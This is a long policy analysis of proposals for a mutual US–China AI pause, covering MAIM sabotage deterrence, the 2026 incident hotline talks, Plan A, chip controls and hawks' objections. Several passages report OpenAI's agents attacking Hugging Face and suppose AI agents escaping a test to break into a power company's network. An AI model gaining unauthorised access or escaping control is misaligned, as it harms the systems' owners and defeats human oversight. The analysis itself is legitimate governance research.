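*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls the objections of Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's post, constructive. A co-author of Plan A, replying to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argued that transparency and MACD would be a significant improvement on the present even if governments had to settle everything else case by case, and offered to adopt a better structure if somebody proposed one. That reply doesn't explain why a government would carry out a threat that would do it so much harm. This gap matters a lot because the plan's preference for growing hardware over improving algorithms holds only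 within a reversible deal that MACD protects.

### Sabotage without a treaty

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence that needs no agreement, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They assume that any great power would act to stop a rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence. AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so rivals could corrupt a training run or, if that failed, bomb the data centre. They think the United States and China are already in this situation.

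MAIM could help a country that wanted to pause without waiting for China. The United States could slow down and threaten to sabotage any Chinese project that tried to take a decisive lead. Plan A also describes a Plan B, which uses sabotage to buy time. With sabotage, unlike MACD, the attacker doesn't automatically lose its own data centres, so a government would be more willing to use it. A quiet attack might also look like an engineering fault.

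However, China would have the same reason to sabotage an American company that was about to build superintelligence. Hawks do not want that from a policy meant to protect the American lead.

Longterm Wiki lists the main objections to MAIM, which come from MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The first is that progress is hard to observe, so a government might attack an ordinary training run and miss the dangerous one. The second is that nobody has agreed on a red line. MIRI's treaty sets a compute limit, but under MAIM each government has to guess which projects its rival will tolerate.

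The third problem is escalation. The data centres would stay on home soil, so an open strike on them would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, which Plan A tries to avoid by moving them abroad. The critics also think the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and threatens damage that no country could accept, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds and may delay a rival with backup copies of its model by only a few weeks.

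MAIM's supporters reply that it could be a first step towards inspections and cooperation. A government that feared sabotage would have a reason to show its rival that its projects were harmless, and the two could then agree on a red line. MIRI's treaty already sets a compute limit, and cyberattacks are one of the penalties for ignoring it. Under those rules, Washington would have to accept China's right to attack an American company that was building superintelligence.

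## Have Washington and Beijing moved towards such an agreement?

Most of the proposed pauses that depend on China would need its government to sign an agreement, and the rest would still need its cooperation. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 (in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November) and planned a fourth meeting in Miami in mid-December. They agreed to keep talking about the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. By early December, neither government had announced any limit on training runs, chips or the pace of AI development.

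### From the Beijing summit to the September channel

In May Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. He didn't think China would be having these talks if it were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to base the rules on American practices and values and then spread them worldwide, which would be very different from a treaty between equals. China had its own reasons to talk, as it hoped to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls, according to *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

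On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the proposal as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks did not cover export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, the subject China has most consistently wanted to reopen. The Chinese state news agency's summary listed AI among the topics but did not mention Bessent's proposal.

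Five days later the White House announced that China had agreed to a channel for reporting incidents, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. The two countries would also hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and meet again in November.

The main difference between the two texts is that the American one uses “super intelligence”, or SI, and the Chinese one uses “AI”. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the American term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording. Trump uses “super intelligence” for AI in general because he thinks “artificial”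 makes it sound fake. The US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue is therefore not a negotiation about superintelligence in the usual sense, and joining it commits neither government to a view on whether anyone should build it.

The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

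The two leaders' remarks were further apart than the official texts. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI “exactly where it is”, and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI “always under human control”, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He did not say what he thought this required. The principle could justify a long halt if researchers can't solve the problem of control, or no new restrictions if they already have.

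### Shenzhen and the “joint guardrails”

Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of the technology, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Shared testing methods would help a later pause. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, for example, American and Chinese institutes would have to judge the same models, and they would disagree less often if they used the same tests. But Bessent did not mention sharing results or say what should happen if a model failed. He also warned in the speech against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

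Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. China's official summary called for more coordination to manage AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The incident channel had apparently made little progress in two months. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the governments had agreed in principle to explore it, but that its scope and operation were still unclear.

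The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese summary mentions human control but no limits on military systems.

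In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding extends that principle to all major military operations. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how compliance would be monitored. The understanding covers how armies use AI, so both countries could keep to it while training ever more capable models.

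On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would “do some joint guardrails, the two of us”, because super intelligence “may be too super”. He did not say what the guardrails would restrict, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country. The nearest equivalent in the Chinese account is the call for coordination. Trump may have meant the incident channel and the military understanding, or something new.

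Either way, Trump's tone had changed. In September he had called efforts to slow AI development a “SICK conspiracy”. At the Shenzhen summit itself he said the United States opposed “any form of globalist regulation” of the technology. KDLG links the announcement to domestic pressure, since a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. He changed his position under pressure in November and could change it again, in either direction.

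In the same briefing Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres outside the United States. That would rule out Mutually Assured Compute Destruction as proposed, because the plan requires American data centres to be in a third country near China.

The administration's next step was a domestic meeting on 3 December with the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December to monitor model safety, and to set up minimum internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord doesn't bind Chinese companies, and none of these measures caps training.

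The G20 summit near Miami was scheduled for 14 and 15 December, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). Trump and Xi had left the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce for that meeting. Unlike AI, trade had a deadline, because the truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

### What could an incident channel become?

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US government broadcaster VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report incidents in its country. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to handle the reports. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to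 computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

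A channel like this could keep a misunderstanding from starting a war. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and break into a Chinese power company's network. Without a warning, Chinese officials might take the intrusion for an American attack and retaliate. American officials could call to explain what had happened and help both sides contain it.

The same call would do little to enforce a halt, because it would come only after something had gone wrong. A government running a covert project would not report its accidents, and a hotline gives the other government no way to find them.

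Scher and colleagues at MIRI list several steps the two governments could take before a treaty. It is fairer to judge the talks by these steps than by whether they have produced a complete agreement.

| Interim step in MIRI's draft | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open a hotline | Agreed in September, but without published rules or a start date |
| Promise not to use AI to attack power grids and hospitals | None announced; the military understanding only keeps humans involved |
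| Track AI chips at home | No joint plan; the US bill on chip tracking covers exports |
| Warn each other of very large training runs | None announced; the channel covers incidents |

The governments have therefore begun one of the four. Notices of large training runs would be a natural addition, since the same officials could send them through the same channel. The notices would still not limit anything, but they would give each government practice in measuring training compute and checking the other's reports against its own intelligence.

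Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous agents, or to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Planning for an uncontrollable agent would raise the question of when to shut systems down, which is close to the emergency stage of an off switch.

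### What has China said about slowing down?

The Chinese foreign ministry gave its clearest response to the calls for a slowdown on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that “fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition” would only disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Global Times called the essay a “Cold War playbook” for AI.

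This is weak evidence that China would refuse a mutual pause. Guo was answering a question about an essay that also called for the United States to keep advanced chips from China and stay ahead of it. A Chinese official could reject that combination and still accept a halt that bound both countries equally. American officials had also just accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly on the AI industry.

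Chinese officials do express concern about AI itself. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. After the Washington summit, Guo called the dialogue with the United States an important pathway and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. Xi has promoted a governance framework among developing countries and a global community for open-source AI.

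Two of these preferences would complicate the existing designs. A body led by the United Nations would presumably give other countries votes, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft but not MIRI's. Support for open-source AI is harder to accommodate, because an off switch would need limits on publishing models.

In an article on managing AI risk, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, favours graded responses over a fixed red line. He also wants China and the United States to share terms for when developers should slow or stop training.

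A graded scheme might begin with extra tests when a model showed a worrying ability, continue with a joint review and slower training, and end with a halt. (These steps are an illustration, not Liu's own list.) It would suit governments that can't agree in advance on a single level of AI that counts as dangerous, and false alarms would do less harm because the early steps would cause little disruption. But as under Plan A, officials would have to agree at every step about how dangerous a model was, and a government that wanted to delay could argue for months over whether to move from review to slower training.

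Liu is a scholar, and the Chinese government has not adopted his proposal. It still matters that a specialist at a state institute treats stopping a training run as something the two countries could discuss. The China objection assumes that China would not stop, but nobody has tested that assumption. In its official statements, China has neither offered nor refused to stop, and the US government has not publicly proposed that both countries do so.

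### Why do chips divide the two governments?

The United States bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best chip Chinese buyers can get is Nvidia's H200, which is sold under licence and which Bessent describes as second-tier. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the administration announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power on better chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures the next day. Neither government mentioned the dispute in its account of what the two leaders had agreed on AI.

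Washington could relax its export controls and let Chinese companies buy some of the better chips they want, in exchange for inspections and a compute cap. American negotiators have not tried this. The United States has asked China to cooperate on safety without offering chips, which China wants most. Greer kept chips out of the September talks, and the administration then tightened the controls while the dialogue continued.

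Beijing could see a cap on compute as an export control that China had agreed to, unless the cap let China's share of the world's compute grow, as Plan A does. But the more a deal lets China's share grow, the more of its lead the United States gives up.

The controls may also be losing their value in negotiations. Bessent says China has placed few orders for the H200 because it is trying to build its own chip industry, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. Trump said he would accept selling China no chips, but that China would then make its own. His officials disagree on how much to sell, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick having favoured sales and Bessent more hawkish. A Chinese chip industry would also make a future halt harder to verify. American companies have records of the chips they sold, but inspectors would need China's cooperation to count the chips it made.

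Chinese officials also worry that American chips might send information to Washington. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor.

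Designers of a pause want to use tools such as location signals and remote shutdown, and MACD could hardly work without remote shutdown. A Chinese regulator who in 2025 suspected Nvidia of hiding such a function would need very good reasons to accept it openly. The Chip Security Act would make acceptance harder if Congress passed it, because exported chips might then carry a real tracking function that served only the United States.

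A mutual arrangement would be fairer, since American chips would be subject to the same rules, but it would not remove the suspicion completely. Most of the chips in both countries are American designs, so China would still have to trust American engineers about what the hardware could do. Network taps like those Cankaya proposes might be easier for China to accept, because they sit outside the chips.

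### First step, or as far as it can go?

Sisson thinks that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. An analysis by a research centre in Shanghai (Fudan University, 2026) likewise called the long-term prospects for Chinese–American cooperation on AI promising. Events in 2026 give this view some support. In May the governments were discussing guardrails, in September they agreed on a channel, and in November Bessent reported a common position on military AI. A hotline needs reporting rules, technical staff and agreed definitions, which a halt would need too.

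Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is difficult because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still values the dialogue as a way for each government to understand the risks and build some confidence. In a similar assessment of the May summit, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the two countries would manage tensions but not resolve their main conflicts.

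McGuire's view fits the record better so far. Every step has been a promise to talk, to warn or to keep humans involved, and none would set either country back in the race. The governments have been least willing to compromise on chips, where most verification would have to begin.

His explanation is also more worrying alongside Bessent's remark in May that he thought there would be no talks if China were leading. The United States may therefore be willing to negotiate only while it is ahead. If McGuire is right, China will be reluctant to accept limits while it thinks it can catch up. A binding deal would then require China to give up hope of catching up, or both governments to fear AI more than each other. Roytburg (2026) noted in September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the talks continued even as Trump rejected guardrails in public, so private opinion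 in Washington may be more open to guardrails than his speeches suggest.

Still, McGuire was describing the relationship as it stood in autumn 2026. A serious accident or a new president could change what both governments were willing to sign. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that the test was whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements that didn't need a president to settle every dispute. By that standard, published rules for the incident channel would be better evidence of progress than another friendly summit. Advance notice of large training runs would be better still, because each government would have to tell its rival something it would rather keep secret about its AI development.

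## What do China hawks say to a pause that would bind China too?

China hawks often respond to proposals for a mutual pause as if they were proposals for a unilateral one. Scott Alexander mocks this in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue in which a supporter keeps offering a deal that binds China and the opponent keeps replying that America can't stop alone. Qi reports that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said there could be no moratorium on AI without losing the competitive edge to China, which is an objection to a halt by the United States alone.

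No prominent hawk appears to have responded in detail to MIRI's draft treaty or the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Analysts have examined Plan A more closely, but mostly those who favour some cooperation with China. The hawkish case against mutual limits is therefore scattered. Some of it dates from 2023, and some comes from critics of Plan A whose arguments a hawk could use.

### China would sign and then cheat

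Mike Rounds, a Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, opposed the pause proposed in the 2023 letter unless China was “prepared to show evidence that they're going to do the same thing”. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on America's rivals, according to Fox News' *Musk’s push to halt AI development makes no sense*. A few weeks later Jason Matheny, then president of RAND, told a Senate subcommittee that a verifiable international pause would be “close to impossible”, as Fox News' *AI pause cedes power to China, harms development of ‘democratic’ AI* reports.

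Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a response to the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, makes a fuller version of the argument. It compares a deal to the Paris climate agreement, in which the United States promised to cut emissions at once and China promised only that its own would peak around 2030. The article argues that AI gives off no gases for satellites to measure, and that inspectors could not check compliance across a huge country under an authoritarian government. It adds that fear of AI has spread less in China, so China's leaders would have less reason to comply and a deal would slow only the United States.

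The climate comparison doesn't fit MIRI's draft, though it is a good warning against loose promises. Under the Paris agreement, each country chose its own target. MIRI's draft would apply one compute cap to both the US and China, and neither would have to stop before the other. Satellites can already find large data centres, and RAND itself has since studied how to verify such agreements. Mowshowitz points out that the employees asked for the tools to slow down later, rather than to slow down now, and that many opponents ignored the difference.

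Friedman's more difficult objection is that monitoring can show that a country has broken an obligation, but each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He thinks the Chinese state is good at financing and directing industry but badly suited to independent audits and to “externally credible limits on Party discretion”. Designs such as Cankaya's, in which each country checks results on its own computers, address the worry about equipment but can't make the Communist Party accept an unwelcome finding.

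### Even an honest deal would give up an advantage

A hawk can object to a pause without expecting China to cheat. At the 2023 hearing Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that China required its models to display socialist characteristics, and warned that such models could become the world's standard if America ceded its "nascent advantage". In 2026 Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Someone who believes that would see a deal as a defeat if China ended up level, even if both countries kept to it.

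Plan A would bring China nearly level with the United States. China's share of the world's compute would more than double, and compulsory publication would close the gap in algorithms. Tom Davidson of Forethought fears that if the deal then collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would enter the new race much stronger than it is today and might win because of its industrial advantage. He thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. Even so, he calls the objection “far from decisive”, because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination. He would like to see versions of the plan that keep the present balance of power.

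Friedman argues that those versions might fail too. Plan A would attract Beijing because it offers access to algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If a deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. He adds that verification can't help while one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

A calculation shows when the United States and China could both accept the same division of control over future AI. Suppose the United States expects to win 80% of that control in a race, while China, which thinks it can catch up, expects to win 40%. These figures add up to more than 100% because at least one government is too optimistic. Suppose also that a deal would leave a 5% chance of catastrophe. A government should then accept any share *s* for which 0.95 × *s* is at least (1 − *r*) × *p*, where *r*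 is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the share the government expects to win if it doesn't.

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 38% | No, the demands add up to 114% |
| 20% | 67% | 34% | No, but only just |
| 40% | 51% | 25% | Yes, with 24% left to bargain over |

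Even if perfect verification cut the remaining risk from 5% to zero, the demands in the first row would still add up to 108%, so no deal would be possible. The governments would have to fear the race more or agree more closely about who would win it. If their expectations added up to exactly 100%, any reduction in risk would leave room for a deal.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China may never feel it is falling behind, since it already leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other industries. One of Plan A's authors replied that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, and that if China caught up, it would become somewhat less interested while the United States became somewhat more interested. This reply has a weakness, because a deal also needs the leading country to want it.

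Pressure might change China's calculation. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. In the calculation above, a credible threat would reduce the 40% that China expects to win without a deal. Hawks might support the threat, but they would have to give up a permanent lead to get China's signature.

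### Slowing America helps Beijing whatever follows

NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that Trump wrote of the proposed slowdown, “the only one that is happy about it is China”. He was attacking the American companies' own calls to slow down, but a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog applied the idea to a mutual deal. The AI Futures Project gives a covert Chinese effort less than a 10% chance of success in its scenario, and concludes that China would have no reason to try one. The reader replied that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China could sign the deal, keep a secret effort going and benefit even if that effort never produced anything.

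The argument leaves out what China would give up. Its declared laboratories would also have to stop, and under Plan A's assumptions inspectors would be watching 98.5% of its chips. If both countries stopped at today's level, China would remain months behind with a much smaller stock of chips. The argument is therefore weak against a strict halt in which the covert project fails, but stronger against Plan A, because China's position improves there even if it never cheats.

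The same reader also summarized Plan A more bluntly, as the United States giving up part of its lead so that the world gets several years of safety research, knowing that China will cheat a little and eventually leave. Some supporters would probably accept that description. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the alternative is, not on whether China also benefits.

Beijing did not seem happy with Amodei's proposal. The state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert whom Qi quotes, thinks a slowdown would help the Americans: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Commentators in each country suspect a slowdown would benefit the other, but they were reacting to proposals that treated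 the two countries differently.

### Inspectors would learn too much

Inspections under a pause could be used to collect intelligence. None of the hawks named so far has argued this point in detail, but it may be the objection that American companies and generals would press hardest. Friedman warns that each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections this way. Plan A aims to declare and monitor about 99% of the world's AI compute, which would leave few places to hide legitimate secrets. Friedman says the plan's own assessment rates work to protect data centres from indirect leaks, through signals such as power use, as not started or not on track.

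A domestic experiment in 2026 gives some idea of the resistance Chinese inspectors would face. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. By late November Mowshowitz reported that the companies were giving evaluators some but not all of the promised access, because even a company with nothing to hide about its conduct has intellectual property to protect. Chinese inspectors would meet more resistance than these evaluators, which were independent organisations whose help the companies had sought.

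The designers answer with the sealed check, which would protect commercial secrets better than a visit by experts, if engineers can make it secure. Friedman suggests asking for less, with managed access to declared civilian data centres only. That would be easier for the Pentagon to accept, but it would leave unchecked the military sites where a hawk would expect China to cheat.

### Talks would weaken the export controls

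Hawks regard American control of advanced chips as the main reason China is behind. In its scenarios for AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic likewise attributes the democracies' lead in compute to their own innovation and to American export controls. Hawks fear that talks about safety would end with Washington offering China chips. Friedman's list of worthwhile steps gives that fear some support, because it includes “conditional export-control relief”.

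Negotiations over other goods have already put pressure on chip policy. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Washington held back from harsher action on chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and on Chinese companies that copied American models. One reason was that China could again restrict rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against everything else, including the war in Iran.

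A treaty would not have to loosen export controls. MIRI's draft lets Washington keep its veto over sales of chip-making equipment, and the inspections it proposes would make smuggled chips easier to find. The AI talks of 2026 haven't weakened the controls either. But a binding deal would require China to give up far more than a hotline would, and Beijing would surely expect something in return.

### Amodei wants the lead and the talks

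Amodei shares many of the hawks' beliefs. In January 2026 he said selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China was “a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea”, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In his September essay, he warns that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and asks democracies to keep their lead “as large as possible”. He also writes that pacing AI globally will require cooperation with China, KPBS reports.

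Amodei tries to reconcile these aims by using America's lead to make room for a slowdown. If export controls and action against smuggling and distillation keep China further behind, American companies can slow down for longer without losing first place. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research. Meanwhile, the United States would seek agreements with China, starting with the easiest. In his November essay, he praised the White House for agreeing to the incident hotline but insisted that it not loosen export controls. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also backed three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, that Congress was considering for the annual defence bill.

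In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress similarly recommend extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, and funding verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements. They say they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they recommend measures that would be useful either way.

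The New Indian Express article objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. It draws on a model of a race between a leader and a follower, from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the two, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure both sides are that there is a prize to win. Both may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but fear betrayal. In the fourth outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it.

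Amodei's plan assumes the fourth outcome and uses chip controls to stop the sprint. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it runs short of chips. By the article's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing.

The criticism is fair about China's motives, because a shortage of chips won't persuade Chinese leaders that AI is dangerous. It might even convince them that talk of danger is a cover for containment. But the controls can still affect what China can do. In Gan's model, a rival with less compute is easier to deter from cheating. Amodei's policy could therefore help keep an agreement in place, though it could also make one harder to reach.

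He also proposes a speed limit on AIs that improve themselves, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but according to the article, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 may be a better guide. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, and left out underground tests because other countries could not detect those. By that logic, the first limits on AI should cover things inspectors can already count, such as chips in large data centres.

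### How Beijing answers

Chinese officials have mostly answered American arguments about containment and said little about a mutual pause. The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. According to the podcast, China has also begun to argue that banning distillation would be an unfair trade practice.

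Kendra Schaefer, who researches technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, said on the firm's podcast that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning a lot of regulation. But she said it rejects the idea that China's own progress is the problem. If she is right, Chinese officials might discuss a rule that limited both countries equally, but not one whose stated purpose was to keep America ahead.

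Open models would be a difficult issue even under a rule that applied equally to all sides. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, now build on Chinese originals, giving Beijing international influence it would be reluctant to lose. According to the podcast, only a major security incident might change its mind. But the podcast also suggests, based on China's handling of Covid-19, that the government would close itself off rather than share what had happened. An accident in China might then lead to strict controls there without making a joint agreement any easier.

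### Objections that would survive a Chinese signature

Some people who cite China would oppose a pause even if China had already stopped. Trump thinks the warnings about AI are a hoax. Johnson believes AI companies can regulate themselves. Semafor reports that when Plan A appeared, accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, dismissed its premise that superintelligence would be dangerous. Kokotajlo answered that his group is not against growth, and that people can enjoy the abundance AI might bring only if they avoid the risks. Neither his answer nor better inspections in China would persuade anyone who thinks the risks are imaginary.

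A separate worry is that a pause would reduce competition. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best American ones. He told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. A treaty between governments might avoid the legal problem, but it would still stop smaller companies from catching up if it froze every company at its current level. Plan A deliberately lets them catch up, and hawks dislike it for that reason.

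Other critics fear state control of computing. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog said that having the American and Chinese governments monitor all compute in real time was at least as frightening as superintelligence. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that Plan A's rules resemble American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Under such rules, factories and buyers register with the government and accept inspections, and hardly anyone else notices. He guesses that the chip industry, now about as heavily regulated as the average American industry, would join the most regulated 5%.

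Ordinary phones and laptops would be exempt, because an AI chip costs about $40,000 and nobody can easily replace one with many small chips. Plan A estimates that training a single frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's consumer devices, which no government could assemble in secret. Alexander also lists rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 with little protest. They require chipmakers to check who their customers are, certify the physical security of the buildings where the chips go, and send the chips to an outside laboratory for testing. He concedes two serious drawbacks. Governments might have to tax consumer devices temporarily if production grew very fast, and companies could not train new open-weight models after 2030.

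His comparison is convincing about who may own chips but less so about what passes through them, which is the main concern of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* The critic fears that the devices Plan A would install in data centres could let a government read almost anything people asked an AI to do. Of the roughly 100 billion H100-equivalents the plan would permit, only 100,000, or about one in a million, would come with a guarantee that companies keep no record of customers' requests. A further 100 million would have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. The plan's co-author replied that every alternative except a full halt would probably bring worse surveillance. The co-author also said the plan would still work with much stronger privacy and without the ban on open models; if so, little would be lost by making both changes.

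### Has a conditional proposal changed anyone's mind?

No prominent China hawk appears to have dropped an objection to a pause because the proposal also bound China. Conditional proposals do have supporters in Washington, including seventeen Democratic senators who in September 2026 asked Trump to seek common rules with Xi for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, wants both countries to stop training and releasing new models until they can be sure of keeping control. She also says America should try to win the race if it can do so safely. Her position shows that someone who wants America to win can support a mutual freeze, but it doesn't show that she supports the freeze because it would bind China.

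Among the China hawks, Amodei has come closest to supporting a pause, though he still opposes one. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now wants to slow down, but he gives other reasons for the change: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a conditional promise to stop is no easier to obtain from an AI company than an unconditional one. A company that promised to stop if its rivals did would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what they were doing, which companies seldom do. He would prefer one company to stop on its own terms and resume if the others didn't follow. Governments would face a similar difficulty. Rounds asked in 2023 for evidence that China would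 stop, but he doesn't appear to have said what evidence he would accept.
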